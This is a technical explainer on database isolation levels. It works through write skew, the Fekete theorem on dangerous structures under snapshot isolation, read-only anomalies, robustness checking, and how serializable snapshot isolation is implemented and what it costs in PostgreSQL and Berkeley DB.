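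PostgreSQL's SERIALIZABLE level works like REPEATABLE READ but also monitors for combinations of reads and writes that could produce a non-serializable result. The manual gives the example of a table that holds 10 and 20 in class 1, and 100 and 200 in class 2. Transaction A adds up class 1 and inserts the sum, 30, into class 2, while transaction B adds up class 2 and inserts 300 into class 1. If they ran one after the other, the second would include the first one's new row and get 330. REPEATABLE READ lets both commit with 30 and 300, whereas SERIALIZABLE rolls one back. Before version 9.1, PostgreSQL's SERIALIZABLE provided only snapshot isolation, so even the strictest level allowed this anomaly.

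Oracle still uses the name SERIALIZABLE for snapshot isolation, in the first-updater-wins form that Fekete and colleagues described, so two doctors can leave the same shift even at Oracle's strictest level. OceanBase notes that Oracle's only other level is READ COMMITTED. In 1995, Berenson and colleagues described that level as moving a transaction's start timestamp forward at every SQL statement, which allows lost updates and read skew. Oracle's *Database Architecture* says that invariants declared as assertions have their concurrency problems resolved by default, but the isolation level still matters for rules that exist only in application code.

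MySQL has the strongest-sounding default of the four. Oracle's *MySQL 9.5 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.5* gives REPEATABLE READ as the default for InnoDB, MySQL's usual storage engine, and says that a transaction's first read establishes its snapshot. Oracle's *InnoDB Transaction Model*, in the version 9.7 manual, adds that ordinary queries take no locks. The couple's withdrawals can therefore both commit at MySQL's REPEATABLE READ, although the locking level of the same name would prevent this. MySQL's documentation also warns that after updating some rows, a transaction may see the table "in a state that never existed in the database", because it sees the latest version of those rows alongside older versions of others. SERIALIZABLE makes ordinary reads take shared locks, but the documentation describes it as mainly for special situations, such as distributed transactions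 and troubleshooting.

SQL Server comes closest to the locking levels of 1995. Its REPEATABLE READ keeps read locks on rows, which stops the two withdrawals, and its SERIALIZABLE also locks the ranges that a transaction has searched. Snapshot isolation is available as SNAPSHOT, but an administrator has to enable it first. Marek, in *PostgreSQL's MVCC is bad. So is everyone else's*, calls row versioning in SQL Server an optional extra. Gigoyan (2026), in *5 common SQL Server transaction problems (and how to solve them)*, lists all three of the standard's phenomena.

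A database can also provide stronger isolation than the level's name suggests. YugabyteDB, a distributed database that accepts PostgreSQL's commands, nominally defaults to READ COMMITTED, but Yugabyte's *Isolation levels* explains that this setting gives snapshot isolation unless an administrator turns on a separate option. A team that moves an application between databases therefore has to compare what the levels do, even when their names match.

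Many databases also let each transaction choose its own isolation level, so a strict transaction may run alongside weaker ones. Berenson and colleagues warn that a transaction at a lower level may produce invalid data, which a later transaction at a higher level can read and use. The application's designers are responsible for preventing this. For example, a serializable payroll run can pay an employee for ten hours in a day because two managers added their assignments at read committed.

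## What pattern lies behind every failure of snapshot isolation?

The bank withdrawals, the doctors' shift and the eight-hour limit involve different data and rules, but all three show the same pattern when we use what each transaction read and wrote to work out which would have had to come first. Fekete and colleagues proved in 2005 that every non-serializable history under snapshot isolation contains this pattern. The proof is short, but it requires adapting the conflict arrows to databases that keep several versions of each item.

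### Three kinds of dependency

The earlier conflict arrows follow the order in which the steps happened, but under snapshot isolation the time of a read matters less than which version it returned. The versions of an item have a clear order, which is the order in which their writers committed. Fekete and colleagues use it to define three dependencies from a transaction T to a transaction U:

- Write-read dependency: T writes a version of an item, and U reads that version.
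- Write-write dependency: T writes a version of an item, and U writes the next version.
- Anti-dependency (or read-write dependency): T reads a version of an item, and U writes the next version.

In each case, T has to come before U in any equivalent serial order. With an anti-dependency, if U had gone first, T would have read U's version or a later one. The arrow runs from T to U even if U wrote its version before T read.

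Searches count as reads here. If T's snapshot does not include an insert, update or delete by U that would have changed the result of T's search, there is an anti-dependency from T to U.

The dependency graph of a history has one node for each committed transaction and one arrow for each dependency. If the arrows form no cycle, the transactions can be ordered so that every arrow points forward, and running them one at a time in that order gives the same result. If the arrows form a cycle, no such order exists, because each transaction in the cycle would have to come before itself.

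### Which arrows can join concurrent transactions

The rules of snapshot isolation restrict when the two ends of an arrow can happen.

In a write-read dependency from T to U, U reads a version that T wrote. That version was in U's snapshot, so T must have committed before U started. In a write-write dependency, T and U both wrote the same item and both committed. First-committer-wins would have aborted one of them if they had overlapped, so again T committed before U started.

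Two transactions, T and U, can overlap when there is an anti-dependency from T to U. T can read x from its snapshot while U writes a new version of x, and neither rule forbids this. U can also start after T has committed. But U cannot have committed before T started, because T's snapshot would then contain U's version or a newer one.

| Arrow from T to U | What snapshot isolation guarantees | Can T and U be concurrent? |
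|---|---|---|
| Write-read | T commits before U starts | no |
| Write-write | T commits before U starts | no |
| Anti-dependency | T starts before U commits | yes |

So if there is any arrow from T to U, T starts before U commits. If T and U are also concurrent, the arrow is an anti-dependency.

### The theorem and its proof

Atul Adya, whose 1999 doctoral thesis at MIT developed much of the theory of these graphs, had already found part of the answer. Ports and Grittner credit Adya with the observation that every cycle under snapshot isolation contains at least two anti-dependencies. Fekete and colleagues showed where in the cycle they are. Their Theorem 2.1 can be put as follows:

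*If a history produced under snapshot isolation is not serializable, its dependency graph has a cycle, and every cycle contains three consecutive transactions A → B → C such that A and B are concurrent, B and C are concurrent, and both arrows are anti-dependencies.*

A and C may be the same transaction. The proof picks the transaction that committed first and works backwards from it:

1. Take any cycle. Let C be the transaction in it that committed first, let B be the one just before C in the cycle, and let A be the one just before B.
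2. Suppose B and C did not overlap. If B committed before C started, then B committed before C did, which contradicts the choice of C. If C committed before B started, there could be no arrow from B to C, because an arrow requires B to start before C commits. So B and C are concurrent, and the arrow between them is an anti-dependency.
3. Suppose A and B did not overlap. If A committed before B started, then A also committed before C did, because B started before C committed. This again contradicts the choice of C. If B committed before A started, there could be no arrow from A to B. So A and B are concurrent too, and their arrow is also an anti-dependency.

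Fekete and colleagues also give a way to picture why the two anti-dependencies have to be adjacent. They treat all of a transaction's reads as happening at its start and all of its writes at its commit. A write-read or write-write arrow then leads from one transaction's commit to another's later start, and an anti-dependency leads from one transaction's start to another's later commit. Since every arrow goes forward in time, a cycle can only get back to where it began by arriving at some transaction's commit and leaving from its start. This requires one anti-dependency coming in and another going out.

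Cahill and colleagues call two such consecutive anti-dependencies in a cycle a dangerous structure, and the transaction in the middle the pivot. The pivot read something that a concurrent transaction overwrote, and it overwrote something that a concurrent transaction had read. The cycle may need more transactions to lead from C back to A. If write-read and write-write arrows join them, they all start after C commits and finish before A starts, so each runs entirely while the pivot is open. Long cycles of this kind therefore need a pivot that stays open for a long time.

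### Write skew as a cycle of two

The couple's withdrawals give the smallest possible cycle. Transaction 1 read y = 80 and transaction 2 wrote the next version of y. Transaction 2 read x = 70 and transaction 1 wrote the next version of x.

```
                 read y, then 2 replaced it
                ---------------------------->
transaction 1                                  transaction 2
                <----------------------------
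                 read x, then 1 replaced it
```

Transaction 1 committed first, so it is C in the proof. It is also A, and transaction 2 is B. Each transaction has an anti-dependency coming in and another going out, so either can count as the pivot. The doctors' graph is the same with rows in place of balances. In the managers' graph, each arrow starts at a search that found no assignments and ends at the insertion that would have changed its result.

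A cycle can also form when nobody has an invariant in mind. NYU's *How to Make Snapshot Isolation Serializable* gives an example in which x is 3 and y is 17. One transaction copies y to x while another copies x to y. In a serial run, both items end at 3 or both end at 17. Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the old value, so the two values are swapped, leaving x = 17 and y = 3. The graph is built only from reads, writes and versions, so one can look for dangerous structures without knowing the invariants. If the graph has no dangerous structures, every invariant that the transactions preserve individually is safe, even if nobody has declared it.

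### A printout that no serial order can explain

A transaction that only reads can cause an anomaly under snapshot isolation, as a 2004 paper showed. For some years after snapshot isolation was defined in 1995, researchers had assumed this was impossible. *A read-only transaction anomaly under snapshot isolation*, a summary of the 2004 paper, explains why the assumption seemed obvious. A read-only transaction gets all its data from one committed snapshot, so if the updates around it are serializable, its results should be too.

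The counterexample is another pair of bank accounts, a checking account x and a savings account y, both at 0. Three transactions use them:

- The deposit (transaction 1) adds 20 to y.
- The withdrawal (transaction 2) takes 10 from x. If this makes x + y negative, the bank allows it but charges 1.
- The printout (transaction 3) reads both balances and prints them for the customer.

Under snapshot isolation they can run like this:

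r2[x=0] r2[y=0] r1[y=0] w1[y=20] c1 r3[x=0] r3[y=20] c3 w2[x=−11] c2

The withdrawal starts first, when both accounts are empty, so it adds the charge and writes −11. Before the withdrawal commits, the deposit commits and the customer prints the balances, which show 0 in checking and 20 in savings. None of the six possible serial orders gives this outcome.

| Order | Printout (x, y) | Final x |
|---|---|---|
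| deposit, withdrawal, printout | −10, 20 | −10 |
| deposit, printout, withdrawal | 0, 20 | −10 |
| withdrawal, deposit, printout | −11, 20 | −11 |
| withdrawal, printout, deposit | −11, 0 | −11 |
| printout, deposit, withdrawal | 0, 0 | −10 |
| printout, withdrawal, deposit | 0, 0 | −11 |
| *the history above* | *0, 20* | *−11* |

A customer worried about an overdraft would conclude from the printout that the deposit had arrived in time. Fekete and colleagues remark that the printout would embarrass the bank if a regulator asked how the charge came about. Brooker's *What Fekete's Anomaly Can Teach Us About Isolation* tells the same story about a couple who share the accounts, and notes that without the printout the bank could justify the charge by saying that the withdrawal came before the deposit.

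The graph has three arrows. The withdrawal read y = 0 and the deposit overwrote that value, so there is an anti-dependency from the withdrawal to the deposit. The printout read x = 0 and the withdrawal overwrote that value, so there is another from the printout to the withdrawal. The printout also read the deposit's 20, and this write-read dependency from the deposit to the printout closes the cycle. The withdrawal is the pivot, and the deposit committed first, as the proof requires. Without the printout, only the anti-dependency from the withdrawal to the deposit remains, so there is no cycle.

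A computer search can now find this anomaly, which people first found by careful thought. In *Reasoning about Transactional Isolation Levels with Isolde*, Barros, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that looks for histories that one isolation level allows and another forbids. They used it to test the old assumption that a history under snapshot isolation is serializable if its updating transactions are. Limited to three transactions, two items and two values, the tool produced a counterexample with the same pattern of reads and writes as the bank's. It also printed the order in which the updates committed, with the "deposit" first, and the only order in which they are serializable, with the "withdrawal" first. The read-only transaction reads between the two commits, so it gets a state that does not exist in the serial order.

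Ports and Grittner prove that this can happen only if C committed before the read-only transaction took its snapshot. A read-only transaction writes nothing, so only a write-read arrow can lead into it. That arrow comes from a transaction that committed before the snapshot, and C committed no later than that transaction, because C was the first in the cycle to commit.

The bank's stored balances of −11 and 20 are valid, since the withdrawal followed by the deposit would have produced them. Only the printout is wrong. Ports and Grittner show how the same kind of anomaly can break a rule that matters to a business. A shop tags each receipt with the current batch number. At the end of the day, one transaction closes the batch by raising the number, and another then reports that batch's total. The total must not change after it has been reported. However, a transaction that read the old number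 before the batch closed can insert its receipt after the report, so the reported total is too low.

The same example shows that a history with two consecutive anti-dependencies can still be serializable. Suppose the report read only the receipts and not the batch number. There would still be an anti-dependency from the report to the new receipt, and another from the new receipt to the closing of the batch. But no dependency would lead from the closing back to the report, so the history would be serializable in the order report, receipt, closing. A database that aborts a transaction whenever it detects two consecutive anti-dependencies, as PostgreSQL's serializable level broadly does, will therefore abort some harmless transactions.

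### From runs to programs

Theorem 2.1 describes a run that has already happened. Someone about to run an application under snapshot isolation wants to know whether any possible run could go wrong, and there are far too many runs to test. In the 1990s, two official auditors had to certify that Oracle's SERIALIZABLE level, which is snapshot isolation, gave serializable results on TPC-C, a standard benchmark. They told Fekete and colleagues that they did so by "thinking hard about it".

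Fekete and colleagues replaced this with a graph whose nodes are programs. There is an arrow from program P to program Q if some run under snapshot isolation could produce a transaction of P and a transaction of Q with a dependency from the first to the second. The arrow is vulnerable if the two transactions could be concurrent, which snapshot isolation allows only for anti-dependencies. A program may have an arrow to itself. For example, the couple's two withdrawals can be two runs of one program, each on a different account.

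In this static graph, a dangerous structure consists of a vulnerable arrow from R to P, another from P to Q, and a path along the arrows from Q back to R (or Q and R may be the same program). Fekete and colleagues prove that if the graph has no dangerous structure, every run of the application under snapshot isolation is serializable. If some run were not serializable, its dependency graph would have a cycle with two consecutive anti-dependencies between concurrent transactions. Replacing each transaction in that cycle with the program it came from would give a dangerous structure in the static graph.

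The programs' graph may contain a dangerous structure that never becomes a cycle in any actual run, so the test can flag a safe application as unsafe. But as long as the graph includes every possible dependency, any application that passes the test is safe.

Two shortcuts make the test practical. If no program has vulnerable arrows both coming in and going out, there can be no pivot, so there is no need to search for cycles. If two transactions always write a common item when an anti-dependency arises between them, that anti-dependency is not vulnerable, because first-committer-wins prevents both from committing if they overlap.

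### TPC-C is safe and SmallBank is not

TPC-C dates from 1992 and models a company that takes orders, receives payments and delivers goods from warehouses. It has nine tables and five programs: New-Order, Payment, Delivery, Order-Status and Stock-Level.

At first Delivery looks like a pivot. Order-Status reads delivery dates that Delivery writes, so a vulnerable arrow runs from Order-Status to Delivery. Delivery searches for the oldest undelivered order in a district. If it finds none, a concurrent New-Order could add one and change the result, so a vulnerable arrow also runs from Delivery to New-Order.

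However, no single delivery attempt can have both arrows. If Delivery finds no order, it writes no delivery date for Order-Status to miss. If it finds one, new orders don't affect its choice, because they get higher numbers and Delivery takes the lowest. Fekete and colleagues therefore split Delivery into two programs, one for each outcome. After the split, no program has vulnerable arrows both coming in and going out, so TPC-C is serializable under snapshot isolation.

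*TPC-See?* (Jaffray, 2024) points out that a database offering only snapshot isolation will pass TPC-C, even though the benchmark's rules require serializable execution, because its five programs cannot expose the difference. Good results on TPC-C therefore do not show that a database would protect another application from anomalies.

SmallBank is a smaller benchmark in which each customer has a savings and a checking account. Vandevoort, Fekete and colleagues (2025), in *Using Read Promotion and Mixed Isolation Levels for Performant Yet Serializable Execution*, set out what its five programs read and write. Leaving aside the lookup of the customer's name, which no program changes, they are:

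| Program | Only reads | Reads and updates |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | savings, checking | nothing |
| DepositChecking | nothing | checking |
| TransactSavings | nothing | savings |
| Amalgamate | nothing | both accounts of one customer, checking of another |
| WriteCheck | savings | checking |

A pivot needs to read something that it does not update, and to update something that another program reads. Only WriteCheck does both. It adds up the two balances to decide whether to charge a penalty for overdrawing, then changes only the checking account. TransactSavings can change the savings balance in the meantime, which gives a vulnerable arrow from WriteCheck to TransactSavings. Balance can miss the change that WriteCheck makes, which gives a vulnerable arrow from Balance to WriteCheck. Balance can also read what TransactSavings wrote, and that closes the cycle:

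Balance ⇒ WriteCheck ⇒ TransactSavings → Balance

The double arrows are the vulnerable ones. This is the read-only anomaly again, with Balance as the printout, WriteCheck as the withdrawal and TransactSavings as the deposit. To make SmallBank safe under snapshot isolation, a developer would have to change the programs so that one of these arrows is no longer vulnerable.

TPC-C and SmallBank are easier to analyze than real applications because each has only five programs, and those programs do not change. Drawing the arrows can take knowledge that is not in the code. For example, Fekete and colleagues mention that a program that opens an account can't affect a search for overdrawn accounts, because a new account is never overdrawn. Cahill and colleagues add that any small change to one program means redoing the analysis and may require changes to other programs. Ports and Grittner considered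 the analysis infeasible for the Wisconsin courts, which had hundreds of tables, more than 20 full-time programmers, and software that generated queries automatically. An administrator may also type in a query by hand, which no analysis done beforehand can include.

### Deciding safety by algorithm

Researchers have since tried to answer this question automatically. They call a set of transactions or programs robust against an isolation level if every run that the level allows is serializable. TPC-C is robust against snapshot isolation, but SmallBank is not.

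The static graph gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for robustness. According to *Robustness against Read Committed for Transaction Templates with Functional Constraints* (2022), Fekete gave the first exact test for snapshot isolation in a separate 2005 paper. The test applies to a fixed list of transactions whose reads and writes are all known in advance.

Read committed needs a different test, because Theorem 2.1 depends on each transaction having one snapshot. At read committed, the reader that found a total of 140 during the $40 transfer saw the old value of x, which the transfer replaced, and the new value of y, which the transfer wrote. The reader therefore had an anti-dependency to the transfer, and the transfer had a write-read dependency back to the reader. Those two dependencies form a cycle with only one anti-dependency.

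*Robustness against Read Committed for Transaction Templates* (2021) describes a counterpart to the theorem, called a split schedule, for read committed in databases that keep several versions. In a split schedule, one transaction runs up to a certain read and pauses, the other transactions run one after another to completion, and then the paused one finishes. If a set of transactions can fail at read committed, it can fail in this way. An algorithm therefore needs to check only split schedules, not every interleaving, and can do so in polynomial time. Deciding robustness against the locking version of read committed is much harder. The 2022 paper reports that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

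In practice, the customer or account a program will work on is known only when someone runs it. Vandevoort and colleagues handle this with templates, in which variables stand for the rows. They also let each program have its own isolation level, chosen from PostgreSQL's three. There are infinitely many ways to fill in the variables, but they prove that if any choice leads to a failure, so does a split schedule on a database with only four rows per table. The resulting test runs in polynomial time and is exact for the templates. Every set of templates also has a single lowest safe assignment of levels. For SmallBank as written, that assignment puts DepositChecking at read committed and the other four programs at serializable, and it took less than a minute to find.

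The method does not cover inserts, deletes or searches by condition, so it can't analyse TPC-C, which Fekete and colleagues analysed by hand twenty years earlier. It also ignores foreign keys. Including them makes the problem undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, though it remains decidable for some restricted kinds of foreign key.

Some recent work studies serializability more broadly. *Deciding Serializability in Network Systems* (2026) considers programs that may run in any number of concurrent threads. Checking a general correctness condition of this type is undecidable for such programs, but checking serializability is decidable in the setting that the paper studies. Its toolchain can also produce a certificate proving that a program is serializable. *Augur* (2026) is a tool that predicts violations of view serializability in applications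 that use relational databases. View serializability is a looser standard than an acyclic graph, because it compares what the transactions read and the final state they leave, not the order of every conflict. Vandevoort and colleagues note that the two standards give the same answer for robustness against PostgreSQL's isolation levels.

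## Why does serializability restore the guarantee, and what does it cost to enforce?

An application that fails the static test can still be safe if the database allows only serializable histories. Serializability protects every invariant that each transaction preserves when run alone, even though its definition does not include invariants.

### The proof

Let I be an invariant, and let the database start in a state S₀ that satisfies it. Suppose n individually correct transactions commit in a serializable history. By definition, running them one at a time in some order T₁, …, Tₙ gives the same result. Let Sₖ be the state after the first k transactions in that order.

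1. S₀ satisfies I.
2. If Sₖ₋₁ satisfies I, then so does Sₖ, because Tₖ runs alone from Sₖ₋₁ and is individually correct.
3. By induction, all the states from S₁ to Sₙ satisfy I.
4. The real history has the same result as the serial one, so it also ends in Sₙ, which satisfies I.

An invariant has to hold in every committed state, not just the last one. If the dependency graph has no cycles, the proof covers the earlier states too. At any moment, the transactions committed so far form a subgraph of the full graph, and removing transactions from a graph without cycles cannot create a cycle. The history up to that moment is therefore also serializable, and the same four steps apply to it.

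Each transaction also reads what it would have read in the serial order, so its checks are valid for the state it effectively starts from. In the bank example, the withdrawal that comes second in that order must read the result of the first.

The proof works for any invariant I, and the same serial order works for every invariant. Serializability therefore protects even rules that nobody has declared or thought of, as long as each program preserves them.

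The PostgreSQL wiki shows how serializable transactions can enforce rules too complicated for an ordinary declaration. Its examples use triggers, which are code the database runs whenever a program changes a table. One trigger requires the first six characters of a text to be unique, so before each insertion it searches for a row that starts the same way. If two sessions insert "the river flows" and "the right stuff" at the same time, neither search finds the other row. At SERIALIZABLE, one session fails with an error. When it retries, the trigger finds the other row and reports that "the ri" is already in use.

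### What the guarantee leaves out

Step 2 of the proof assumes that every transaction is correct when run alone. If a deposit program forgets to update the bank's stored Total, it breaks the rule even in a serial run, and no isolation level can help. Programmers can check for such errors one program at a time. Ports and Grittner point out that at weaker levels, they would have to examine each transaction alongside every other transaction that might run at the same time.

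The guarantee also requires all the transactions to run at the serializable level. In another example from the wiki, one transaction removes a person's status as a project manager while another puts the same person in charge of a project. If either runs at a lower level, both can commit.

Even an expert can mistakenly leave some operations at a weaker isolation level. In *Possible G2-item at SERIALIZABLE*, Kingsbury told PostgreSQL's developers in May 2026 that version 18.4 seemed to break serializability about once every 20 seconds. Kingsbury runs Jepsen, a project that tests whether databases meet their stated guarantees. The test explicitly set SERIALIZABLE for transactions with several operations, but it sent single operations without opening a transaction, so they ran at the session's weaker default. Kingsbury confirmed that the anomalies disappeared once the whole session used SERIALIZABLE.

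The database can account only for reads and writes that it can connect to a transaction. In the earlier shop example, a slow transaction adds a receipt to a batch after the shop has closed the batch and reported its total. Ports and Grittner consider a version in which a user looks up the current batch number in one transaction and then requests the report on the previous batch in another. The second transaction reads only the receipts, so although the user knows that the batch has closed, the database has no record that the report depends on the closing.

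The history is now serializable with the report first, then the late receipt, then the closing, even though the closing committed before the report started. Serializability allows this because the equivalent serial order doesn't have to match the order in real time. A stronger condition, strict serializability, also requires that if one transaction commits before another starts, it must precede the other in the serial order. This would rule out the shop's history, because no serial order can put the closing before the report, the report before the receipt, and the receipt before the closing.

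The guarantee covers only the data in the database. An abort restores the data, but it can't recall an email or undo a decision someone made after reading a result. The wiki tells programmers to ignore all query results from a serializable transaction that fails.

### Locking and optimistic validation

Databases traditionally enforce serializability with strict two-phase locking, in which a transaction holds all its locks, including the predicate locks for its searches, until it ends. They usually implement a predicate lock by locking the index range where any new matching row would go.

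If two transactions conflict, one has to wait until the other ends. Every arrow in the dependency graph therefore runs from an earlier commit to a later one, so the arrows cannot form a cycle. However, readers and writers have to wait for each other, and sometimes they deadlock. PostgreSQL's ancestor used locks like these, but its developers replaced them in 1999 with a system that keeps several versions of each row. According to Ports and Grittner, users had become so used to reading without waiting that a lock-based serializable level was not viable.

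Optimistic validation lets transactions run without waiting and checks at commit whether anything they read has changed. Gómez Ferro and Yabandeh propose a version that slightly changes snapshot isolation's commit test. The system still aborts a transaction with start timestamp T if lastCommit(r) > T for any row r it checks, but it checks the rows the transaction has read instead of those it has modified. In the bank example, transaction 2 aborts because transaction 1 has changed x since transaction 2 read it.

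If nothing a transaction read has changed by the time it commits, it would have read the same values had it run entirely at that moment. The order of the commits is then a valid serial order. Read-only transactions don't need the test, because they fit into the order at the time of their snapshot. Gómez Ferro and Yabandeh built their method on HBase, a distributed data store, and found that it allowed about as much concurrency as snapshot isolation. Such a system would have to check searches as well as rows to stop the two managers, because their searches returned no rows.

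Both methods prevent some harmless histories. Suppose the shop closes its batch while another transaction is adding a receipt with the old batch number, and nobody runs a report. The only anti-dependency runs from the receipt to the closing, so the history is serializable with the receipt first. Locking still makes the closing wait, and optimistic validation aborts the receipt's transaction if the closing commits first.

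### Read markers and conflict flags

Serializable snapshot isolation, which Cahill and colleagues introduced in 2008, lets both of those transactions commit. It runs transactions under ordinary snapshot isolation and checks for the pattern in Theorem 2.1. When a transaction has an incoming and an outgoing anti-dependency, both with concurrent transactions, the system aborts one of the transactions involved. It doesn't check whether the rest of the cycle exists, because tracing cycles during every operation would be slow.

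The system keeps two kinds of extra information. A read marker records that a transaction has read an item. Cahill and colleagues call it an SIREAD lock, but it never makes any transaction wait. Each transaction also has two flags:

- The in-conflict flag means that the transaction has overwritten something that a concurrent transaction read.
- The out-conflict flag means that the transaction has read something that a concurrent transaction overwrote.

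A transaction T then goes through these steps:

1. Start. Both of T's flags are off.
2. Read x. The system leaves a marker on x for T and returns the version in T's snapshot. If a concurrent transaction is writing x, or has committed a newer version of it, there is an anti-dependency from T to that writer. The system sets T's out-conflict flag and the writer's in-conflict flag.
3. Write x. T takes a write lock, as it would under snapshot isolation. The system then looks for markers on x from concurrent transactions, including those that committed after T started. For each one, it sets the reader's out-conflict flag and T's in-conflict flag.
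4. Ask to commit. If both of T's flags are on, the system aborts T. Otherwise T commits and releases its write locks, but its markers and flags remain.

An anti-dependency consists of a read and a write of the same item, which can happen in either order. If the write happens second, the system finds the marker in step 3. If the read happens second, the system finds the write lock or the newer version in step 2. It sets both flags in either case.

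A transaction's markers have to remain after it commits because another transaction can still overwrite what it read. The system can delete them only when every transaction that overlapped with it has ended. A transaction may therefore be about to receive its second flag when it has already committed and can no longer abort. The system then aborts the transaction whose read or write revealed the conflict instead.

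Cahill and colleagues' implementation makes two changes to these steps. It aborts a running transaction as soon as one of that transaction's own operations finds both flags on, without waiting for step 4. It also doesn't record conflicts against a transaction that has aborted or is about to abort.

### The two withdrawals again

Suppose that the couple's two withdrawals both write before either commits:

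r1[x=70] r2[x=70] r1[y=80] r2[y=80] w1[x=−30] w2[y=−20]

| Step | What the system finds | Flags of transaction 1 | Flags of transaction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four reads | no conflict | none | none |
| w1[x] | transaction 2's marker on x | in | out |
| w2[y] | transaction 1's marker on y | in | in and out, so it aborts |

The write of y reveals an anti-dependency from transaction 1 to transaction 2, which gives transaction 2 its second flag. Because transaction 2 is about to abort, the system doesn't record the conflict against transaction 1, so transaction 1 keeps a single flag and can commit. Without this rule, transaction 1 would also have both flags, and neither withdrawal would commit.

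In the original history, transaction 1 committed before transaction 2 wrote y. Transaction 1's marker on y was still there, and its in-conflict flag was on. Recording another conflict would have given transaction 1 both flags after it had committed, so the system would have aborted transaction 2. In both versions, the balances are −30 and 80. If the program retries the second withdrawal, it reads a sum of 50 and stops.

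### False alarms

The flags can also make a harmless transaction abort. Take the bank's deposit (transaction 1), withdrawal (transaction 2) and printout (transaction 3), but let the customer print the balances before the deposit starts:

r2[x=0] r2[y=0] r3[x=0] r3[y=0] c3 w2[x=−11] r1[y=0] w1[y=20] c1

When the withdrawal writes x, the system finds the printout's marker and sets the withdrawal's in-conflict flag. When the deposit writes y, the system finds the withdrawal's marker and sets the withdrawal's out-conflict flag. The withdrawal now has both flags, so it aborts when it tries to commit.

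But the printout shows 0 and 0, which is correct if the printout came first, then the withdrawal, then the deposit. There is no cycle, because no dependency leads from the deposit back to the printout. The database can't tell this from the two flags, because they don't record which transactions caused the conflicts or when those transactions committed.

Cahill and colleagues also tested their implementation on every possible interleaving of some small sets of transactions. In the set shown in their paper, one transaction reads x, another reads y and writes x, and a third writes y. Whenever the transactions overlapped, the system aborted one of them, which confirms that the flags catch the pattern. But every abort in this set was a false alarm, because the transaction that reads x and the one that writes y have no item in common, so the three can never form a cycle.

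PostgreSQL avoids some false alarms by keeping a list of each transaction's anti-dependencies instead of two flags. In the proof of Theorem 2.1, the last of the three transactions, C, is the first in the cycle to commit. PostgreSQL therefore ignores A → B → C if A or B commits before C. If A only reads, PostgreSQL also ignores the pattern unless C committed before A took its snapshot. In the history above, the deposit is C and committed after the printout, A, took its snapshot, so PostgreSQL would let all three transactions commit.

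Storing every dependency and searching for complete cycles would remove all false alarms. In a test designed to provoke false alarms, this reduced the abort rate by up to 40 percent. Ports and Grittner decided against it, partly because it takes more memory. They were also concerned about dependencies that run through a user, such as when someone looks up the batch number before requesting the report. An exact search would find no cycle there and let the late receipt commit. PostgreSQL's less precise test raises a useful false alarm in this case and aborts one of the transactions.

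### What it cost in 2008

Cahill and colleagues built their prototype in Berkeley DB, which already offered snapshot isolation and two-phase locking. They changed 692 of its more than 200,000 lines of code. About 40 percent of the changes were for detecting conflicts, and another 17 percent for deleting old markers.

They measured it with SmallBank, in which WriteCheck can be a pivot under snapshot isolation. In one experiment, the tables were small enough that clients often collided, and most transactions took less than a millisecond because commits did not wait for the disk. With 20 clients, serializable snapshot isolation completed about ten times as many transactions per second as locking. This was an unfavourable test for locking, because Berkeley DB locks whole pages and each of the two main tables had only about 100 pages.

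When commits had to wait for the disk, transactions took 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the three methods performed about equally with up to five clients. With ten clients, deadlocks began to reduce locking's throughput. Serializable snapshot isolation aborted noticeably more transactions than in the faster setup, but its throughput stayed close to that of plain snapshot isolation.

With ten times as much data, clients rarely collided, and locking was about as fast as snapshot isolation. Serializable snapshot isolation was 10–15 percent slower, with no advantage to offset its extra bookkeeping. The main reason was false alarms, many caused by the page-level markers. Every transaction read the top page of the index, so any transaction that changed that page conflicted with all the others. Row-level markers would avoid this.

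### PostgreSQL's implementation

PostgreSQL 9.1 was the first production database release to use the method. Ports and Grittner had expected it to suit a database built on snapshots, but it was harder to add than in Berkeley DB. PostgreSQL had never recorded what transactions read, so they had to write a new component to manage the markers. PostgreSQL places markers on rows and on the index pages a search has used, which lets it detect new rows that would have matched the search.

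The markers can also take up a lot of memory, because one long transaction can force the system to keep those of thousands of short transactions that committed while it was running. When space runs short, PostgreSQL replaces many row markers with one on a page or a whole table, and it merges the records of old transactions. This lets it keep accepting new transactions, but it also causes more false alarms.

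Long reports are the worst case, since they read a lot of data and force the database to keep other transactions' markers. Ports and Grittner therefore let a read-only transaction wait for a safe snapshot, one that cannot be part of any anomaly. The report can then run without leaving markers or risking an abort. In 1,200 trials on a busy database, half the waits took less than two seconds, 90 percent took less than six, and none took more than 20.

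Overall, Ports and Grittner put the cost at less than 7 percent compared with snapshot isolation on their two larger benchmarks. One was an extended version of TPC-C that can produce anomalies. With all the data in memory, the serializable level was 5 percent slower than snapshot isolation, and with data on disk they could not measure a difference. The other simulated an auction website where 85 percent of the transactions only read:

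| Method | Requests per second | Transactions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot isolation | 435 | 0.004% |
| Serializable snapshot isolation | 422 | 0.03% |
| Two-phase locking | 208 | 0.76% |

Locking was much slower because people who listed the bids in a category kept blocking people who were placing bids.

Serializable snapshot isolation has a disadvantage when a database sends its changes to copies on other machines. With locking, the serial order is the order of the commits, so a copy that applies the commits in that order always holds a state from the serial order. Under serializable snapshot isolation, a transaction can come earlier in the serial order than one that committed before it, as the bank's withdrawal did. A report that ran on a copy could then show balances that fit no serial order, and the main database could not detect this because it would have no markers from the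 report. For this reason, PostgreSQL did not allow serializable transactions on copies when Ports and Grittner wrote in 2012.

### Faults in the implementations

The proof applies to the algorithm, but the code that implements it can still have bugs. Jepsen's *PostgreSQL 12.3* (2020) reported that concurrent inserts and updates at the SERIALIZABLE level could miss each other's effects, which violates serializability. The bug had apparently existed since version 9.1, about nine years earlier, and the developers prepared a fix. In December 2023, Jepsen reported that MySQL clusters on Amazon RDS routinely violated serializability at the SERIALIZABLE level.

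Kingsbury's mistaken report in 2026 led developers to some real faults in PostgreSQL. One involves savepoints, which let a transaction undo part of its work and carry on. If PostgreSQL detects a dangerous pattern after a savepoint, it raises an error, but the program can return to the savepoint, discard the error and commit. *Possible G2 anomaly at SERIALIZABLE (SSI, doom-before-error)* (Borodin, 2026) proposed a fix. In the discussion, another developer, Zsolt Parragi, argued that the transaction should still abort, because it has seen the data even if the read is undone. In November 2026, the fix was waiting for someone with permission to add it to PostgreSQL.

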